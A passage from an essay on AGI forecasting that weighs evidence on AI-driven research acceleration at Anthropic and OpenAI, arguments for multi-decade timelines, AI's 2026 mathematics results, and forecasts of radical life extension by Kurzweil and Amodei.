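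The size of the effect follows from Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. If training compute used to supply a third of all progress, doubling the overall pace takes about 5.3 times the labour when experiment compute is on trend, but only about three times when it is double the trend. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for the extra chips.

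This is a strong objection, but he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and hasn't seen the company's accounts. Anthropic also needs chips to serve customers and train new models, so its researchers may not have got as many as they wanted. And if the company bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still partly responsible. The distinction between AI labour and extra chips still matters for forecasting, because AI labour can grow as fast as the software improves, while extra chips must be made and paid for each time.

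Tadepalli also thinks the reported uplifts are absurdly high. He used a sevenfold speed-up of labour in an earlier post, but dropped it after working out what it implied. By Greenblatt's formula, seven times the labour is worth about eleven times the compute, so Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI. By similar reasoning, it should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing that AI. Tadepalli doubts anyone at Anthropic would agree.

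OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

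It is probably much larger. He says the alternative offered was GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped researchers, so the answers leave out whatever researchers gain from GPT-5.2 itself. The answers also come from a different company. And people may be as bad at imagining the loss of half their colleagues as they are at estimating how much faster they work. Still, one way of asking gives 1.3 and another gives 12, so an estimate that rests on either answer alone is unreliable.

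His last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have largely caught up on public benchmarks. If the company with the best internal AI researches fastest, companies that fall behind should stay behind. DeepMind's own results on research automation also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models. A year of doubled progress at one rival might also be too short to create a lasting gap, so DeepMind's catching up is stronger evidence against a runaway lead than against faster research.

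### What OpenAI's agents can do unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. It breaks the results down by task, which METR couldn't do.

| Research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, as one would expect if agents are getting better at staying on task. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. If they learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. The figures would instead understate the improvement if researchers began assigning harder tasks.

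Success also varies a lot by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. An average can mislead here because, in the economist Benjamin Jones's (2025) model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. By Amdahl's law, the code that agents can't write limits how much their monitoring can speed up the whole project.

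OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, about double the September figure. These figures measure spending, though, and a researcher with a high total may just be running a more expensive model.

OpenAI's schedule is slower than the AI Futures Project's. In an earlier report with the same main title, from September, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision, so it is a less demanding goal than a SAR. The company also expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

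### What would separate the two readings in 2027?

On one reading, AI labour caused most of Anthropic's acceleration and will soon compound into superintelligence. On the other, extra chips caused much of it, and the gains will stay largely within AI research. Anthropic could mostly settle how much chips contributed by publishing now how much compute it has given to experiments since 2024. If the total stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main explanation is wrong. If it ran at two or three times the trend, Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour effect is too high.

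Without that figure, the pace of progress is the next best test. If the loop is compounding, Anthropic should be progressing at well over twice its old pace by late 2027, perhaps three or four times. If chips account for most of the speed-up, the pace should level off near twice the old one, or fall back when spending on experiments stops growing so fast. A small change wouldn't show which explanation is right, because METR's interval already runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the pace reaches three or four times the old one and stays there, that would fit Davidson's milder bottleneck, in which compute caps the speed-up.

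OpenAI's task figures provide a more concrete check, with the odds of success rising about threefold in both groups between March and October. If they keep rising at the same rate, agents will complete about 70% of the two-to-four-hour tasks by May 2027, and close to 90% in both groups by December. The weak spots matter more than these averages, because a company can't hand its research over to AI that fails at three-quarters of an essential kind of work. A 2027 SAR would therefore require the success rate on model-running code to rise very quickly from 25%.

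OpenAI could also repeat its question about headcount. A company with a SAR would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, so by then the answer should be near 100%, not 40%. Hiring would be a similar signal, since a company that no longer needed human researchers would have little reason to compete for them.

Testing Tadepalli's first objection requires evidence from outside AI research. If a company gets a SAR in mid-2027 and its models also match experts in law, medicine and management by the end of the year, the data problem was much smaller than he thinks. If the company's models are superb at AI research but mediocre at diplomacy after a year, he was right, and superintelligence needs more than automated research.

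Two things could make these tests unreliable. A deliberate slowdown would hold back progress whichever reading was correct. The measurements may also stop tracking progress, since Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of the company's benchmarks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If Anthropic's index flattens in 2027, someone will have to check whether the research slowed down or the tests became too easy.

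## Why do others expect it to take decades?

People who expect decades have four different reasons, which are often conflated. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms and institutions will take decades to put AI to use. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing together at Epoch AI, think that automating the whole economy takes far more data, chips and capital than automating programming. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet think today's AI lacks something essential, and Patel made a similar case in 2025. Others take an outside view, judging AI by the record of earlier technologies. The economist Tyler Cowen comes close to this position.

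| Reason | Main advocates | What takes decades | Could AI match experts soon anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Narayanan, Kapoor | Reorganising firms, professions and laws | Yes |
| Breadth | Erdil, Barnett | Getting the data, chips and capital to automate everything | In some fields |
| Missing ingredients | LeCun, Marcus, Chollet | Inventing AI that works differently | Not with present methods |
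| The outside view | Cowen | Any large rise in economic growth | Yes |

Two of these reasons could hold even if a laboratory built AI next year that outperformed every expert. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics."

### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Then people have to adopt the products and change their jobs, firms and laws to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a leap in invention may change little outside the laboratory for years. Narayanan and Kapoor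 also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect the economic effects to take decades and call this their median outcome, though they give no probabilities.

Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. By 1900, two decades after Edison patented his light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. At least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, according to the economist Chad Syverson in Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018). Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor kept the same shafts and belts, and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines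 in the order of the work, often in a new building. Narayanan estimates that the whole process took about forty years.

Most people still don't use AI much at work. Gallup found that half of American workers had used it by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it every day. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides cite an early estimate that people used generative AI for 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy rises by only 0.125–0.875%.

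Software engineering is a harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because programmers adopted AI very quickly and faced few regulations. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they split the job into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They say AI has compressed only the execution. They cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

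A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. Narayanan estimates that coding was originally perhaps a third of the work. If AI does that third eight times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the job takes 2/3 + 1/24, or 71%, of the original time, so output rises by 41%. Even if AI coded instantly and perfectly, output would rise by only 50%.

Anthropic's contributors also merge about eight times as much code as they used to, yet METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. AI research may turn code into progress more readily than ordinary software work, because a lab can test a new training method on a benchmark without asking customers what they want. If so, evidence about software engineers is a poor guide to AI researchers, whose work matters most to forecasts that AGI will arrive soon.

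### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In September, before METR published its assessment, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to AI research. Anthropic had released a chart of how far it had automated its own work, and some readers took it as a sign that superintelligence was approaching. Narayanan replied on Substack that people were treating six different things as one: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He says none of them guarantees the next.

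A task isn't automated until nobody needs to check the result. A researcher who asks AI to run an experiment and then checks its work has only delegated the task. Even if AI could do every task she can specify, somebody would still have to notice when an experiment answers the wrong question. Narayanan expects people to keep doing this kind of work, which falls between tasks and is hard to write down as an instruction. A fully automated process might also produce more results without more progress. He points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and he worries that researchers who all consult similar models will end up with similar ideas. AI could also build a successor that is only slightly better than itself, just as existing software for tuning models already produces slight improvements.

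METR's findings cast some doubt on the middle steps of this chain. Anthropic seems to have made faster progress without automating the whole research process, so a company doesn't have to complete the steps in order. It is less clear how much of the speed-up AI caused, given Tadepalli's point about extra chips, and nobody has yet tested the last two steps.

Narayanan's chain also doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would still have about a one-in-three chance of happening. He gives no probabilities, so a reader can accept every distinction he makes and still think there is a serious chance of superintelligence in 2028.

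The best reply to the electrical precedent is that factories couldn't electrify themselves, whereas an AI that matched people at everything could reorganise a firm or start a rival with no old habits to change. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) therefore thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will cover the full range of human ability, including the ability to manage other AIs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

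Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI won't remove the need for people to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. They expect law, liability and professional norms to keep people in those roles, and they think societies should insist on it. Their forecast is therefore partly a prediction about what societies will choose. It could fail even if they are right about everything else, because a firm whose competitors have stopped checking their AI's work will be under pressure to stop too.

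Slow adoption also puts few limits on an AI company's work on its own computers, since it can build a better model without waiting for hospitals or law firms. Narayanan points to other limits on superintelligence. A new medicine needs clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Both examples are sound, but neither obstacle affects how soon AI could surpass every programmer or hacker.

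Narayanan agrees, in one sense, with people who say AGI is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy even if they never improved again, once people had spent a couple of decades working out how to use them.

### The rest of the economy

Erdil expects far more from AI than Narayanan does. In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at a start-up that aims to automate all work, gave dates of 2045 or later. But they expected the economy to eventually double every year or two.

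*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) estimated that full automation of remote work was about twenty years away, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. Erdil first estimated how much revenue AI would bring in if it did all of this work. Americans in jobs that can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year, which he scaled up to roughly $20 trillion for the world. If Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, kept growing by the same percentage each year, its revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years.

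Erdil doubts that AI revenue can keep growing this fast. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000. If the growth rate of AI revenue falls by around 30% with each doubling, automating remote work would take decades.

Revenue in 2026 partly supports both sides. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for a time, far faster than the trend Erdil extrapolated. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Getting from $50 billion to $20 trillion would take between eight and nine doublings.

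Erdil also doubts that AI will be vastly faster than people at every job it learns. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills evolution has made easy for people tend to be hard for computers. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that in 2025 language models could answer doctoral-level science questions while robots couldn't reliably assemble furniture. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that AI agents do.

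If this advantage keeps shrinking as the work gets more varied, AI will need about as much computing power as the people it replaces. Erdil assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform about 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10²¹, about one two-thousandth as many. He calculated that in twenty years, $10 trillion a year would buy ten times the computing power of all human brains.

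That calculation has the same weakness as Cotra's biological anchors, because nobody knows whether a job takes as much computation as a brain does. In addition, most of the eight billion brains belong to people who don't work remotely. Changing either assumption could easily move the date by several years.

### Is AI research a short cut?

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett reject the order of events expected by forecasters who think AGI will come soon, in which AI masters AI research first and then uses it to master everything else. They argue that a researcher's job consists mostly of things other than reasoning, such as acting on one's own initiative, working with images as well as text, and keeping track of a long project. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, and automating those would be worth much more. Research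 and development has accounted for only about 20% of labour productivity growth, according to the summary of their argument in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*.

The breadth argument is compatible with a range of dates. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers a conversation from March 2025, Erdil expects American growth to take 30 to 35 years or more to exceed 5% a year, while Barnett expects it to take 10 to 15. The argument also sets no permanent limit on AI. In the LessWrong discussion of Erdil and Barnett's essay, one of them wrote that AI would match or exceed people in virtually every domain in the long run.

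Tom Reed's *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt the short cut. Getting good at solving problems requires problems to practise on, and for many skills these come only from slow, expensive work in the real world. An AI company can generate a million programming exercises overnight, but it may have to wait three years to find out whether its AI gave good advice on a merger.

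theahura's answer is that companies can pay people to let themselves be recorded at work, then train the next model on the recordings. This should work well for bookkeeping, where the recording shows most of what matters. It should work less well for the merger, because the recording ends long before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

The evidence from 2026 is worse for Erdil and Barnett's claim about research than for their claim about the rest of the economy. Erdil had written that automating AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. Yet AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in a year when it failed at most long jobs elsewhere. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) said AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The best models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is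 probably lower now. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Its examples include a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Erdil clearly takes the possibility of rapid progress through software alone more seriously than he did. In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, he thought it would take 40 years before AI could do 99% of remote jobs. In April 2025 he gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without many more chips. By November 2026 he was giving a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, though the definitions behind these estimates differ a little.

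### What current AI may lack

LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person or animal predict the results of an action before taking it. A child who has never seen a particular glass knows what will happen if she pushes it off the table. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. He concludes that text alone will never teach AI what a child knows about the physical world, and that developers need a different kind of system, trained largely on video and other sensory data.

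LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong on long tasks because they write one word at a time. If each word has an independent chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of 5,000-word answers would be right. This argument has failed, since GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a week, and it writes far more than 5,000 words along the way. The formula assumes that models never correct their mistakes, but agents often do.

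His point about the physical world has held up much better, since the big successes of 2026 were mostly in software and mathematics. It matters a great deal if AGI is defined to include physical work such as plumbing, but much less for forecasts of automated AI research.

Marcus's main complaint is that AI systems are unreliable. He thinks systems that learn statistical patterns will keep failing unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that developers will have to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. The best evidence for this unreliability comes from Narayanan's team at Princeton. They point out that an agent with a 70% success rate might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, so a firm can give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it close to useless without supervision. The team measured how consistent agents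 were, how well they handled small changes, whether they recognized their mistakes, and how much damage their failures did. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Developers can make an agent somewhat more reliable by running it several times and keeping the answer that passes a test. This works when a computer can check the answer, so it helps least in management, law and other work where answers are hard to check automatically. Of all the sceptical claims about current AI, Marcus's has weakened the least in 2026, although we can't tell from it how long the problem will last.

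Chollet argues that a system can become skilled at any task it has practised enough, but that its intelligence depends on how efficiently it learns tasks it has never seen. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles called ARC to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models did badly on them until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 solved more than three-quarters of a version of the test. Chollet's team has since released harder versions. Narayanan draws on Chollet's idea that people build all their concepts from a few "atoms of meaning", which they can recombine when they meet something new.

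### What mathematics settled

The hardest test of these doubts in 2026 came from mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with the help of AI.

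The models could not have memorised these answers, because nobody knew them. That refutes the strongest version of the novelty argument, which holds that a language model can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have already written. Narayanan said in July that AI seemed nowhere close to the great moments of human insight, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems. His remarks are now dated because, at least in mathematics, the exceptions have become too important to set aside.

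Solving these problems doesn't weaken Chollet's narrower claim about how efficiently AI learns. The models that solved them had trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their success doesn't show that they could learn an unfamiliar skill from three examples.

Proofs are also unusually easy to check, and even some people who are very impressed by AI's progress think this matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have even odds of completing software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the results were easy to check. Yet it gave slightly less than a 30% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

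### Why Patel changed his mind

In 2025 Patel argued that AI was held back by its inability to learn on the job. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next beginner. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions are. A new employee may be of little use for the first few months, but becomes valuable by learning what the boss likes and which mistakes to avoid. A model starts each conversation without that experience, except for any notes it can read. Patel thought there was an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

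He hasn't withdrawn the argument, but he now expects the gap to close sooner, and his newer date for superintelligence, which Mowshowitz also reports, is 2030. After AI's sudden advance in mathematics, he expects AI research to speed up so much that AI may discover how to learn on the job long before people would have.

The strongest reply to every argument about missing ingredients is that a critic can correctly identify what AI lacks without knowing how long it will take to supply. In 2023, for example, models were poor at multi-step reasoning, but developers had made them much better at it by the end of 2024. A world model might take thirty years to invent, or a laboratory might publish one within a year. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet would have a much stronger case that AGI is decades away if they could show that AI is unlikely to help find whatever is missing, but AI's results in mathematics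 make that harder to show.

Patel's reply has a weakness too, since it depends on the feedback loop in AI research. If that loop stalls for lack of chips, people will have to find the missing ingredient themselves, and his 2025 argument for a later date will apply again.

### Two per cent a year

American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Someone who knew only this history would expect growth of about 2% to continue. In the talk *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Cowen says human bottlenecks will hold growth to about 2.5%, half a point above that trend. After twenty years, the extra half point would make a country about 10% richer than it would otherwise have been, which is a valuable gain but far short of a singularity.

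Earlier technologies also took a long time to affect output. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, according to the IMF (2025). Industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to affect total output much. Computers didn't become common in American businesses until the 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit.

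The figures from late 2026 fit this pattern. The economist Jason Furman estimated on 9 November that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. The effect is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports. He called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Unemployment was 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs.

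Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is a tiny share of all layoffs, since American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Some of these companies may also be using AI as an excuse. New York State asks firms that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor report that by late May 2026 only one had said yes, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres employed 319,000 more people than it would have if the previous trend had continued.

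Layoffs are probably a poor measure of AI's effects, however, because firms that need fewer people can hire fewer and wait for others to leave. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. In a survey of executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using, while 21% had made them in anticipation of what AI might do.

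All this supports the view that AI spreads slowly, but it is very weak evidence about when a company will build AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the crucial progress to happen first inside an AI company, so they too would have expected ordinary GDP figures in 2026, and those figures do little to settle the dispute.

The steady 2% also depends on the starting date. For most of history the world economy took centuries to double in size, and then the Industrial Revolution cut this to decades. An economist in 1750 who extrapolated from the past would not have predicted this. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that most innovations raise productivity growth only until everyone has adopted them. The effect lasts much longer for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and for inventions that improve the process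 of invention itself. AI could be both, though they still consider its effect on productivity uncertain.

Erdil gives another reason growth could speed up. Every technology so far has needed people to work with it, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI and robots could do all the work, they could build more chips and robots, and the workforce would grow as fast as factories could make them. If each machine produced enough in a year to pay for a second one, the workforce would double every year.

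Erdil doesn't expect growth to accelerate much until AI has automated a large part of the economy, so his GDP forecast for the next several years would look much like Cowen's.

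## How soon after AGI might people become posthuman?

AGI would not by itself change anyone's body or brain, so forecasting a posthuman world also requires estimating how long the other technologies would take once machines could do the research. Kurzweil expects brains to merge with computers sixteen years after human-level AI. Amodei thinks biology could make up to a century's worth of progress in the first five to ten years. Neuroscientists who answered a 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2125 for the first digital copy of a human brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would kill everyone before anyone could be enhanced.

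### Kurzweil's three dates

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, "longevity escape velocity" around 2032, and the singularity in 2045.

People reach "escape velocity" when each year of research adds at least a year of life. The biological theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). Some leading biologists were then saying that medicine could lengthen life by perhaps 30% at most. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposed life extension, replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey agreed with him in *Escape Velocity* (2004). The first treatment wouldn't have to stop ageing. If it gave a 70-year-old twenty more healthy years, researchers would have that time to find the next treatment.

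In a 2025 interview with the podcast network TWiT, Kurzweil said that medical progress currently gives people back about four months of life for each year they live, and that by 2032 it will give a diligent person back a full year. The gain would have to triple in seven years, growing by about 17% a year. Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil expects AI to do this by moving biology from the laboratory to the computer, where it can screen millions of molecules and simulate their effects. People would still die of accidents, violence and infections.

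Kurzweil's date has slipped a little. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter that shares its title with an essay by Amodei, quotes him giving 2029 at a conference in 2024. He gave 2030 in his book that year, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), and by 2025 he was saying 2032.

Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Tiny robots would enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and connect it to computers, according to DevX's *Ray Kurzweil predicts millionfold intelligence increase by 2045*. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, so intelligence would have to double every nine or ten months between 2029 and 2045.

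It isn't obvious whose intelligence Kurzweil means. In an older interview with WNYC Studios, he predicted a billionfold increase by 2045 in the intelligence of human and machine civilisation as a whole. Computers could supply nearly all of that increase even if human brains stayed the same. Kurzweil would probably reject this distinction between people and machines, since he told Fortune that putting language and purpose into a machine is "a way of us expanding who we are". But if a better machine counts as an expanded human, people could still disagree in 2045 about whether he was right, even if their brains hadn't changed.

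### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Those five to ten years begin once there is AI that he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

His argument depends on how biology has advanced so far. He estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If skill matters that much, a much larger number of clever researchers could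 make such discoveries perhaps ten times as fast, and could work on most of them at once.

Amodei doubts that even this workforce could fit a century of progress into one year. Cells take days to grow, animal studies take months, and some experiments can't be designed until others have finished. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because researchers can run more experiments in parallel even if they can't speed up each one.

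He also suggests that human lifespans could double to 150. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his reasoning that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". This is the weakest part of his case. As he acknowledges, much of the earlier rise came from preventing child deaths, and a country can make that gain only once. A second doubling would require keeping very old people alive on a scale medicine has never achieved. An average of 150 would also be well above the longest verified human lifespan, Jeanne Calment's 122 years.

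Bostrom's 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology people can now foresee, including mind uploading and an end to ageing. This is also why he thinks delay would lead to more deaths. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but will probably take longer than his five to ten years. The two may disagree less than it seems, since Bostrom was writing about superintelligence and gave no number of years. They differ on how much a very intelligent mind could work out about the body without doing experiments.

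### Ten times the research, the same ten-year trial

Suppose a drug against ageing would normally take 30 years to develop: 20 years of research, then a ten-year trial to see which participants survive. If AI made the research ten times faster, it would take two years and the total would fall to 12, so the whole process would be only two and a half times faster. Even if AI did the research instantly, the trial would still take ten years.

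The delay grows when researchers need the results of one trial to design the next treatment. Three generations of drugs developed this way would take 36 years, even with research at ten times its present speed. Escape velocity requires something like this succession of treatments.

Amodei's reply is that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of deaths that a trial must observe supports him. If a treatment multiplies the death rate by r, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

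31 / (ln r)²

deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A drug that halves the death rate (r = 0.5) needs about 65 deaths, while one that cuts it by a tenth (r = 0.9) needs about 2,800. About 5% of 80-year-olds die each year, so a trial with 2,000 of them would reach 65 deaths in less than a year. To detect the weaker drug in three years, the same researchers would need about 20,000 people.

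This helps much less with a drug that slows ageing than with one that reverses it. Among adults, the risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. Suppose a drug makes people age at half the normal speed from the day they start taking it. After one year, they are biologically only six months younger than people who took a placebo, and their death rate is about 4% lower. It is 20% lower after five years and 35% lower after ten. Even a very effective drug would therefore show little benefit at first, and greater intelligence could not shorten the wait for the participants to age.

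Researchers could instead measure something that changes faster, such as chemical marks on DNA that track a person's age. A trial might then take two years. But researchers would have to show that improving the marks makes people live longer, and the convincing way to do that is a long survival trial. Better simulations could reduce the need for one, as Amodei hopes, though researchers would have to check the simulations against real people too.

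Some delays are easier to remove. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Regulators usually approve drugs for particular diseases, so a general treatment for ageing might need new rules, which a government could write during the research. AI has already sped up the early stages for some drugs. Sanders reports that in September 2026 Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a new trial of rentosertib, a lung disease drug it created with generative AI. The trial is expected to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks, and designing the drug faster doesn't shorten that treatment.

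### Can medicine outrun ageing?

The doubling of death rates with every eight years of age also shows how far medicine is from escape velocity. An adult's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each year of age. To cancel this, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8% every year. In rich countries, death rates among older people have typically fallen by 1–2% a year, which offsets between six weeks and three months of each year of aging. Kurzweil's figure of four months would require a fall of nearly 3% a year.

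The main evidence against Kurzweil comes from a 2024 study by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, which examined the longest-lived populations between 1990 and 2019. Average lifespans in rich countries rose by about three years per decade for most of the twentieth century, a rate demographers call radical life extension, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Olshansky's team found that gains have since slowed. It expects at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100, as the German medical journal sportärztezeitung reports. Three years per decade is less than a third of escape velocity, so Kurzweil's forecast requires much faster gains than the rate these demographers consider implausible this century.

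Curing diseases one at a time would produce this kind of slowdown. A child saved from measles may live another 80 years, but an 85-year-old saved from a heart attack soon faces cancer, dementia or a stroke. As fewer people die young, fewer large gains remain.

But Olshansky's team concluded that radical life extension is implausible "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed". A researcher interviewed by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the apparent limit a glass floor, and said that past data can't show whether it will break. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, from the longevity advocacy blog Fight Aging!, argues that earlier medicine produced small gains because it treated the diseases of old age but not their cause. Both points are fair, since a trend from a period without any treatment for ageing is weak evidence of what such a treatment would do.

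Nobody has one yet, though. A leading idea is partial cell reprogramming, which tries to make adult cells young again without turning them fully back into stem cells. Reprogramming that goes too far can make cells lose their function or become cancerous. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a specialist in cancer biology, doubts that this or any other prominent method could let people live as long as they like without serious side effects. Gefen found that most work on ageing is still in cells, animals or small early trials, and that much of it targets a single disease. To reach escape velocity by 2032, a treatment would have to go from that stage to large, repeated gains in six years. That is about half the time allowed for one drug in the example of tenfold faster research.

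### Joining brains to computers

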